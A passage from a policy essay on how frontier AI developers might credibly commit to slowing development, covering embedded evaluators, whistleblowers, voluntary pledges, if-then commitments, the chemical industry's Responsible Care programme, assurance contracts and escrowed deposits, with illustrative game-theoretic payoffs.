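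OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

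As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a rival deciding whether to slow down, this is a bigger gap. The assessments test whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. That is important, but a rival would learn little from the results about whether OpenAI was racing. In the example's terms, the pilots could change the rival's estimate of the danger from OpenAI's systems without much changing p, the rival's confidence that OpenAI will restrain itself.

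The terms have improved since the summer, at least at Anthropic. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Evaluators at OpenAI can now at least tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to its pilot.

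Evaluators are also short of time and staff. The team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face had three people, who spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers' (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026); Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI). Apollo's assessment will take four months. If the race really had a 20% chance of ending each month, a breach discovered only at the end of such an assessment would have gone undetected for as long as restraint can survive. Continuing access could shorten the delay if evaluators reported problems as they found them.

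### Secrets and independence

The evidence that best explains a developer's progress may also be the most useful to its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, since publishing everything to slow the race could speed it up. But a company with something to hide would make the same argument, and an outsider cannot tell whether the redactions protect sensitive details or conceal a problem.

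Suppose inspection leaks secrets, which lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and only developers that restrain let inspectors in. Mutual restraint is then worth 5 to each developer instead of 6. With a penalty of 4, others must now catch a racer more than 75% of the time, instead of 50%, before mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If every developer had to admit inspectors, racers would lose 1 too, and the threshold would return to 50%. This is a reason to require inspection of every developer, even those that would volunteer.

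Evaluators can also leak information without meaning to. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an obvious target for anyone who wants either company's secrets.

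A rival can decide whether to restrain without learning those secrets, as long as it gets a verdict it can believe. Bucknall and colleagues give the Open Skies Treaty as an example of cooperation between rivals. The treaty let states fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors of fixed resolution, which limited what inspectors could see. An evaluator could likewise restrict what a rival learns by examining everything and announcing only whether a developer had stayed within its limit. But the arrangement would then depend entirely on the evaluator's reputation.

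That makes the evaluators' independence very important, but the developers choose who evaluates them. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against this kind of commercial tie (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, though OpenAI may only have considered making one. thezvi, who relays the report, says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

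METR has fewer such ties. It takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and computing credits (METR's *Featured Research*), and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. It still depends on the companies for access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. So far it doesn't seem reluctant, since it criticised Anthropic's report in May, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. But one good relationship is weak evidence, and METR would be more tempted to be lenient if a bad verdict triggered a large penalty.

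### Employees who speak up

A large secret project needs many employees, and they can report things that no evaluator thought to ask about. Suppose 50 people know of a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, which is enough for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium when the penalty is 4. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls below 40% and racing is dominant again, so small changes in how safe people feel can decide whether a deal holds.

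The conditions at OpenAI are discouraging in this respect. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they may deter others. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make employees less afraid to talk.

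Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Two independent methods that each catch 30% of racers will together catch 51%, just past the first threshold. But the methods must be independent, and most current ones are not. A developer that wanted to hide a project could keep it from both its auditors and its embedded evaluators with a single decision about access. An outside count of chips or a legally protected whistleblower does not depend on that decision, so either could add more than another invited evaluator would, even if that method caught fewer racers by itself.

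## Public pledges and joint commitments

Inspectors and whistleblowers can report a breach only if a developer has made a specific promise. Frontier developers have made many public promises, most of which carry no legal penalty if broken. Such a pledge can still change a developer's choice if breaking it would harm the developer, or if the pledge changes what rivals do.

In the two-developer example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer does better by keeping a public promise only if breaking it would lower its payoff by more than 2 through lost staff, customers and goodwill. Developers that promise nothing don't face this loss, so those most inclined to race have a reason not to sign, or to sign something vague.

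### Why a developer might keep its word

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes three ways an industry's code of conduct can influence companies that face no formal penalty. Other members or the public can shame companies that fall behind. Managers can come to share the code's values. Companies can learn better methods from one another, which helps most when good practice saves money.

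Shame has more effect when it reaches people the company needs. Amodei tries to use this pressure by asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. However, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters in recruiting. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. A company that races to set a good example therefore adds to the problem it wants to solve.

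A written pledge also gives outsiders a common reference point. Without one, staff, journalists and rivals may each have their own idea of responsible conduct, and a company can dispute all of them. But King and Lenox warn that a shared standard can become a "smoke screen". It makes companies that would have responded differently to public pressure look alike, so the worst performers are harder to identify. A promise that outsiders can measure is much less open to this abuse than a promise to be careful.

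### Promises triggered by danger

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated level of capability, and to delay development or release if they are not ready. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, written by someone who had helped develop the idea, gives an example about weapons. The commitment applies once a model could give a malicious person with no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

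People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to such a promise. Those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing. But keeping the promise becomes expensive just when a developer has an unusually capable model to sell. Tests also cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, so the developer has to judge how close to the trigger it is willing to go.

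By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced they would produce similar ones. Some promises were firmer than others. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment as needed. Google DeepMind said that if its safeguards weren't ready it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it an alternative to pausing.

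These frameworks bind each developer separately. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose extending the pause to rivals. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work too. Developers then analyse the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

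The weak point is getting the other developers to stop. A developer that announces a pause has told its rivals that they can now race alone, which has a payoff of 8 in the example. Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to make them stop: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange, but it relies on the same reputational loss, which has to exceed 2.

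### A race with enforceable pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare pledges with punishment for all unsafe play. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. They share smaller profits along the way in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability r.

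When the prize is large and the race short, the profits along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r, so they earn s(1 − r) times as much per round. Mutual safety is better for the pair when that is below 1, which means

r > 1 − 1/s.

The developers don't calculate their best choice. Instead, members of a population copy whoever is doing well, with an occasional random experiment. Safety tends to spread when it does better than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires

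r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 50% faster than safe ones (s = 1.5), a pair of developers does better when both are safe once the risk passes 33%, but the population favours safety only above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone. Their payoffs imply that this zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67%, because unsafe play is best against both safe and unsafe opponents. Above that, safety is the best reply to a safe opponent, and the game is a stag hunt.

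Han and colleagues then let each developer offer a pledge to play safe, which takes effect only if both offer it. They model five types of developer. Two types keep the pledge, playing safe against other signers and unsafe against anyone who refuses to sign. One of these also punishes cheats, who sign and then play unsafe. Open racers refuse to sign and play unsafe, but they aren't punished. The fifth type refuses to sign but plays safe anyway.

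Punishment slows a cheat down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main simulations. The punisher slows down too, from 1 to 0.7 if punishing is a small burden and to a standstill if it is a large one.

| Risk to an unsafe winner | Better for the pair | With pledges | With punishment for all unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Open racers dominate | Cheap, effective punishment suppresses much of the unsafe play |
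| 33% to 78% | Safety | Signers who punish dominate at the lower end, safe non-signers at the upper end | Expensive punishment leaves a lot of unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety dominates | Safety dominates |

At a risk of 60%, pledges reduce unsafe play for most combinations of how much punishment harms the cheat and the punisher. The pattern is similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Halving the institution's sanction reduces over-regulation at low risk but makes pledges less effective in the dilemma zone.

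Refusing to sign is unattractive in much of the dilemma zone because signers race against anyone who refuses. In the two-developer example, a refuser would get the payoff of 3 for mutual racing instead of the 8 for racing alone. This is a good reason to make a pledge conditional on the other side's signature, as in an assurance contract.

But the pledges in this model are voluntary only until both sides have signed. After that, a side that cheats risks being caught and losing two-thirds of its speed, probably a far harsher penalty than bad publicity would be for a real company. Even in the model, some sides cheat when punishment is inefficient. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as one possible remedy, but don't model how large that damage would be.

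The comparison with blanket regulation also depends on who suffers from a disaster. An unsafe developer in the model can lose only its own gains, so at s = 1.5 the model treats unsafe play as socially beneficial even with a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range in which punishment counts as over-regulation would shrink and might disappear.

Han and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that a regulator may not know the risk early in a technology's development. Pledges leave developers free to respond to the risk as it becomes clear. In the model, though, developers learn by copying what succeeds over many races, and frontier developers may not get many.

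### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a joint pledge with almost no penalties for breaking it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989, after the accident at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel persistent offenders but had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote their study. They note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry body can impose.

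King and Lenox tracked 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with that expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these owned about a third of the plants.

Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so without the comparison with non-members, a member could have cited its own falling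 emissions as proof that the pledge was working.

However, companies choose whether to join, and those that do may already have different pollution trends. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, strict clean-air rules in New Jersey might make a company more willing to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several estimates, it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average improvement.

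The two studies disagree about method, but both found that the pledge did not help. Together they are good evidence that a promise without outside checks or penalties can leave behaviour unchanged for a decade. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion to the programme's design before 2002, when it had no third-party certification.

Frontier AI differs from the chemical industry in ways that could make pledges more or less effective. King and Lenox note that the more successful nuclear scheme had fewer companies to coordinate, weaker competition between them, and the backing of a regulator. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, but they compete fiercely. The chemical companies were also trying to protect their shared reputation, which a trade body can do by improving public perception without cutting emissions. An AI developer that fears a disaster from its own systems has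 a more direct reason to keep its promise.

### Promises that lapse when a rival races

Keeping a promise might have raised a chemical company's costs, but it might make an AI developer lose the race for good. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore suggests that voluntary commitments can contain an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival that doesn't follow the commitments is close to building more capable models.

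The clause protects a careful developer but weakens the pledge, because breaking the pledge now damages a developer's reputation only if its rival has kept its word. If that damage is 2.5, a developer needs to be about 86% confident that its rival will show restraint, up from 50%.

If the developers can react quickly, the same clause can help. Suppose a developer that sees its rival racing can switch to racing halfway through the period. The rival then gets 8 for half the period and 3 for the other half, an average of 5.5, which is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. The threat works even if breaking a promise doesn't hurt a developer's reputation. But it requires fast verification, and the rival must know that the developer won't use the clause if the rival shows restraint.

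Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Because the promise depends on Anthropic's lead rather than on how its competitors behave, a competitor level with Anthropic would release it from the promise even if that competitor were careful. A competitor therefore could not secure Anthropic's restraint by showing restraint itself. The new terms have a reasonable defence, since a pause by a company with no lead might only leave less careful companies in front. But the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when a race is most dangerous.

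The change also showed that the original promise had done little to bind Anthropic, which could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. The Carnegie Endowment primer had warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The change did not prevent Anthropic from listing its shares that November, whatever its effect on the company's reputation.

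### The pledges of autumn 2026

By September, Anthropic was again calling for restraint, this time by the whole industry. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making the models safe.

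Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first step, which is to be monitored. A company can keep that promise while racing as fast as before. No developer has promised to stay below a stated rate of progress, so evaluators have no agreed limit to check against.

Amodei went further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can, or how he would find out that it couldn't. This if-then commitment doesn't define its condition, so nobody outside the company could tell when Anthropic had broken it.

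The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, contains more definite duties. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
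3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary for now. Trump called it "morally binding".

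None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Zuckerberg could sign even though he had rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month. He called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. In the example, a signatory could follow every provision and still receive the payoff of 8.

The Accord also resembles Responsible Care in that it specifies teams, audits and committees, but not how safe the resulting models must be. It improves on the early chemical programme by asking for outside auditors from the beginning. However, it leaves each company's own board to enforce repairs, and the other signatories have no formal way to punish a company that ignores its auditors.

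Existing law could help enforce public pledges. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is investigating several leading AI companies. If it treated false public claims about safety as deception, a company that broke its pledge could face legal penalties as well as embarrassment. But the penalties would be for misleading people, so a company that openly withdrew its pledge might avoid them.

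### Six weeks and a share listing

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Whenever a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research was exempt.

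Unlike the Accord, these measures require a developer to give something up, though how much is less clear. Anthropic could keep improving and releasing models it had already trained, and its researchers could use an older model during the 14 days. If the three unreleased models that METR counted between July and late October had all advanced the frontier, the rule would have applied for six weeks in about four months. The slowdown would depend on how much better each new model was at research than the last.

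The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot even confirm the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety research and which makes models more capable. Embedded evaluators could help with both problems if Anthropic gave them the schedule and let them report on it.

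The post also accuses Anthropic of self-interest. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, and the announcement came eleven days after trading began. The author argues that the products that brought in revenue arrived on time, while the delay affected a training run that nobody could see. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines.

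That rise is weak evidence because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes the same day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The post includes this caveat. The decision to delay also predated the listing. According to the post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, even if the timing of its public announcement was convenient.

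The suspicion also predates the listing by more than a year. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged Clark and Amodei sincere. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI.

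Anthropic's past behaviour suggests more than a pure publicity campaign but less than a consistent willingness to accept losses. The Tech Trenches post reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. A company interested only in publicity would have had good reason to advertise that sacrifice at the time, but Amodei described it on social media months later. But in February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

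A rival cares less about whether a company's restraint is sincere than about whether it will last. If customers and investors reward caution, even a selfish company has a reason to keep its pledge, as advocates of reputational incentives hope. But Anthropic can end its delay whenever those rewards change. A rival would learn much more from a promise that Anthropic could not withdraw alone, or would have to pay a large sum to break.

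## Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties

In June 2026, five months before announcing its own delay, Anthropic made a conditional offer to slow down. If developers had a way to check on one another, it wrote in an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The condition would spare Anthropic the illustrative payoff of 0 for restraining alone in the two-developer example. But stating an expectation commits no one to pausing, so every developer could state one and they could all keep racing.

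An assurance contract would turn such offers into obligations. It binds its signatories only once enough parties have signed, so a developer that fears others will not join can still sign first without having to restrain itself alone. To discourage cheating once the contract takes effect, each signatory can also be required to post a bond or put a deposit in escrow, which it loses if it breaks the agreement.

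### What the parties would have to settle

| Term | Question | Anthropic's offer, as Felstead quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Which developers can sign? | Several well-resourced ones at or near the frontier, in several countries |
| Threshold | How many must sign before the contract binds anyone? | No number |
| Obligation | What must signatories stop or slow? | Frontier development, by an unstated amount |
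| Trigger | What event starts the obligation? | Open |
| Adjudicator | Who decides whether the trigger has occurred, or whether somebody has cheated? | Open |
| Duration and exit | When does the obligation end, and who may leave early? | Open |
| Penalty | What does a cheat lose? | None |

Anthropic acknowledged most of these gaps. A credible pause, it wrote, has to "specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

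Vague terms cause trouble even without bad faith. Altman pledged, with no money at stake, to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but the pledge did not define the evaluators' access. Anthropic therefore could not show that OpenAI's narrower pilots had broken it.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, made an unconditional appeal to all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the laboratories' lack of confidence that others would follow. An assurance contract would have addressed this, since a laboratory could have signed and carried on working until its rivals signed too. But if the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma, each would have kept training even if it trusted the others to pause, so the contract would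 also have needed a penalty.

The signatories could also be employees. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?* proposes surveying researchers about when they would act on their safety concerns, followed by a conditional pledge to walk out. A company that lost enough researchers would struggle to race, whatever its managers wanted. That threat weakens as AI does more of the research, which is a reason to organise any such pledge early.

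### Why developers might not sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. He has two reasons not to help, because his work may be wasted and because he may get the dike without working.

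Suppose the mayor promises to start work only if enough residents volunteer. Nobody's effort is then wasted, but a resident who expects enough volunteers without him still gains 50 by staying at home. If the mayor instead promises to start only if every resident volunteers, the dike won't be built if he stays at home, so he no longer gains by doing so.

A contract that binds the developers only if both sign it has the same effect. This assumes for now that signatories keep their word and that both developers would race without it.

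| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

A never does worse by signing than by refusing. But if B refuses, A gets 3 either way, so mutual refusal is still an equilibrium. The problem grows with the number of parties. For a town of 25 residents who must all agree, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and only one of them produces a dike.

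If signing lowers a developer's payoff by even 0.1, through legal fees and nervous investors, a developer that expects the other to refuse will also refuse, which makes pessimism self-fulfilling. A gains from signing only if 3p exceeds 0.1, where p is the probability that B signs, so p must be above about 3%. Two developers should be able to have that much confidence in each other. If A needs the signatures of four rivals who decide independently, it must think each of them is at least about 43% likely to sign.

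Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who signed if the contract fails. Suppose a sponsor promises 0.2 to any developer that signs when the other refuses. Ignoring the cost of signing, A gets 3.2 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 6 instead of 3 if B signs, so signing is strictly better in both cases. Even after the signing cost of 0.1, A gets 3.1 if B refuses. If both developers sign, the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a similar example, in which a donor who pledges $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him gains $20 if the campaign succeeds and collects the bonus if it fails.

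The sponsor in Tabarrok's model is an entrepreneur who profits when the contract succeeds. The sponsor of a pause in AI development would more plausibly be a foundation or a government, which would have to accept the risk of paying if the contract failed.

That risk is real if one developer prefers racing. Suppose B values mutual restraint at 2 instead of 6. B will refuse to sign whenever it expects A to sign, and the sponsor will owe A the bonus. Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown suggests that at least one company might think this way. A small bonus can be enough for a developer that only doubts whether its rivals will sign, but not for one that would rather race.

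Tabarrok also considers a large group whose members value the public good differently and keep their valuations private. If those valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the sponsor's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the contracts cannot raise much money in most realistic conditions, because organisers struggle to identify enough people who value the good above some floor. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, but their real valuations are harder to discover because each has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance in the hope of better terms.

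### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

The economists Bagnoli and Lipman showed in 1989 that, in theory, people will voluntarily pay for a public good if they get their money back when contributions fall short. A university fundraising experiment that approached 3,000 households supported this, but the promise of a refund raised contributions by only about 20%. Raising the money already in hand from 10% to 67% of the target increased contributions almost sixfold. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) also found that automatic refunds made only a weak difference, and that optional refunds, which people chose afterwards, worked relatively poorly. An assurance contract should therefore release its signatories automatically if it misses its threshold, but this may attract them less than an early commitment by a large developer would.

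Bonuses have done better. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and could watch the pledges accumulate. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so the group always gained by funding it.

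| If pledges fell short | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on pledges from the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

The difference in success between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but restricting the bonus to early pledges saved money. When students could earn the bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds and then failed to coordinate. A sponsor of a pause might limit the bonus to developers that sign within, say, the first month.

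In theory, any bonus larger than the cost of signing is enough, but Cason and colleagues saw fewer successes with a 10% bonus than with a 20% one. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, had already found that people responded to bonuses broadly as predicted, but with systematic deviations. The deviations fitted a model in which people make mistakes more often when those mistakes cost them little. A bonus of 0.2 in the two-developer example could therefore be too small to rely on.

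Tabarrok concludes from this research, in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), that refund bonuses work. He invented them and helped run several of the tests, so independent replication would be valuable. The students also had no opportunity to cheat, because they could not withdraw their pledges, whereas a developer could sign a pause and then not carry it out.

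### How large a deposit has to be

Once both developers have signed, the original temptation returns. Racing still pays 8 instead of 6 against a developer that complies, and 3 instead of 0 against one that cheats. Now let each developer put a deposit D in escrow, and suppose evaluators catch 80% of breaches. Racing carries an expected penalty of 0.8D, so mutual compliance is an equilibrium if

0.8D ≥ 2, which is the same as D ≥ 2.5,

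and compliance is the dominant choice if

0.8D > 3, which is the same as D > 3.75.

The deposit must generally be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the probability of losing the deposit. The harder cheating is to detect, the larger the deposit must be.

| Share of breaches caught | Deposit that makes mutual compliance an equilibrium | Deposit above which compliance is dominant |
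|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 15 |

Signing is no longer risk-free if the deposit is between 2.5 and 3.75. With a deposit of 3, for example, if both developers sign and then cheat, each expects 0.6, compared with 3 without a contract. A developer that complies while the other cheats still gets 0. After signing, each developer will comply only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. A barely adequate deposit therefore brings back the doubt that the assurance contract was supposed to remove, which is a good reason to aim for 3.75.

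Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, work out a similar rule for any number of parties with different costs and benefits. First, each party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone declines, the institution refunds everybody and nobody has an obligation. If all pay, it refunds only those that go on to make their full agreed contribution. Let c be a party's contribution, a its cost per unit and b the benefit per unit that comes back to the party itself. The deposit must satisfy

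D > (a − b)c.

For example, a party whose contribution costs it 10 and brings it 4 must deposit more than 6. This rule assumes that the institution detects every missing contribution. If it detected only 80% of them, the deposit would have to exceed 7.5. The rule also requires the largest deposit from the developer with the most to gain from racing, which will probably object to paying more than the others.

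If refunds are complete, paying the deposit never leaves a party worse off in this scheme. But if the institution keeps a small fee, there are exactly two equilibria, one where everybody pays and one where nobody does. The plain assurance contract has the same weakness, and a bonus for those who pay when others don't could fix it here too.

In the version of the scheme published in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), the institution returns each deposit as soon as its owner contributes. That suits a one-time payment, such as a contribution towards a dam, but a developer that has agreed to restraint can start racing at any point before the agreement expires. If evaluators need three months to discover a breach, the escrow holder should keep the deposit for at least three months after the obligation ends. Otherwise a developer could cheat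 during the last three months and collect its deposit before anyone noticed.

### Who holds the money and who receives it

Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the World Bank could hold the deposits for agreements between countries. It would only have to resist demands to return forfeited money, which they consider far easier than collecting fines afterwards. For a contract between companies, a bank could hold the deposits, and a separate adjudicator could decide who had complied, using evidence from evaluators. Separating these roles matters because a holder that kept forfeited deposits would profit from every breach it found.

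Gerber and Wichardt also point out that each party could bear the burden of proving that it complied. This makes cheats easier to penalise, but some honest developers will fail to prove their innocence. Suppose the change raises the share of cheats who lose their deposits from 80% to 95%, and the share of compliant developers who lose theirs from zero to 15%. The gap is still 80 percentage points, so the required deposits remain 2.5 and 3.75. The change only imposes an expected loss of about 0.4 on a compliant developer with a deposit of 2.5. Reversing the burden of proof helps only if it raises the share of cheats penalised by more than the share of compliant developers penalised, and it is difficult to prove that a secret training run does not exist.

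The choice of who receives a forfeited deposit affects developers' incentives. If the deposit goes to charity, a developer that complied while its rival cheated receives no compensation. Suppose instead that it goes to the other developer, unless the adjudicator has found that developer in breach too. With a deposit of 3, a developer that complies while its rival cheats expects 2.4 in compensation. If it cheated as well, it would expect only about 1.1, even counting the chance that the adjudicator would catch its rival and miss it. Compliance is therefore the dominant strategy, whereas the same deposit paid to charity would have required 60% confidence.

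This arrangement gives each developer a financial reason to accuse the other, so it needs an adjudicator that both trust. A compromise would be to pay the victim part of the deposit and spend the rest on safety research, though the victim's share would have to be large enough to matter.

### Large prizes and small budgets

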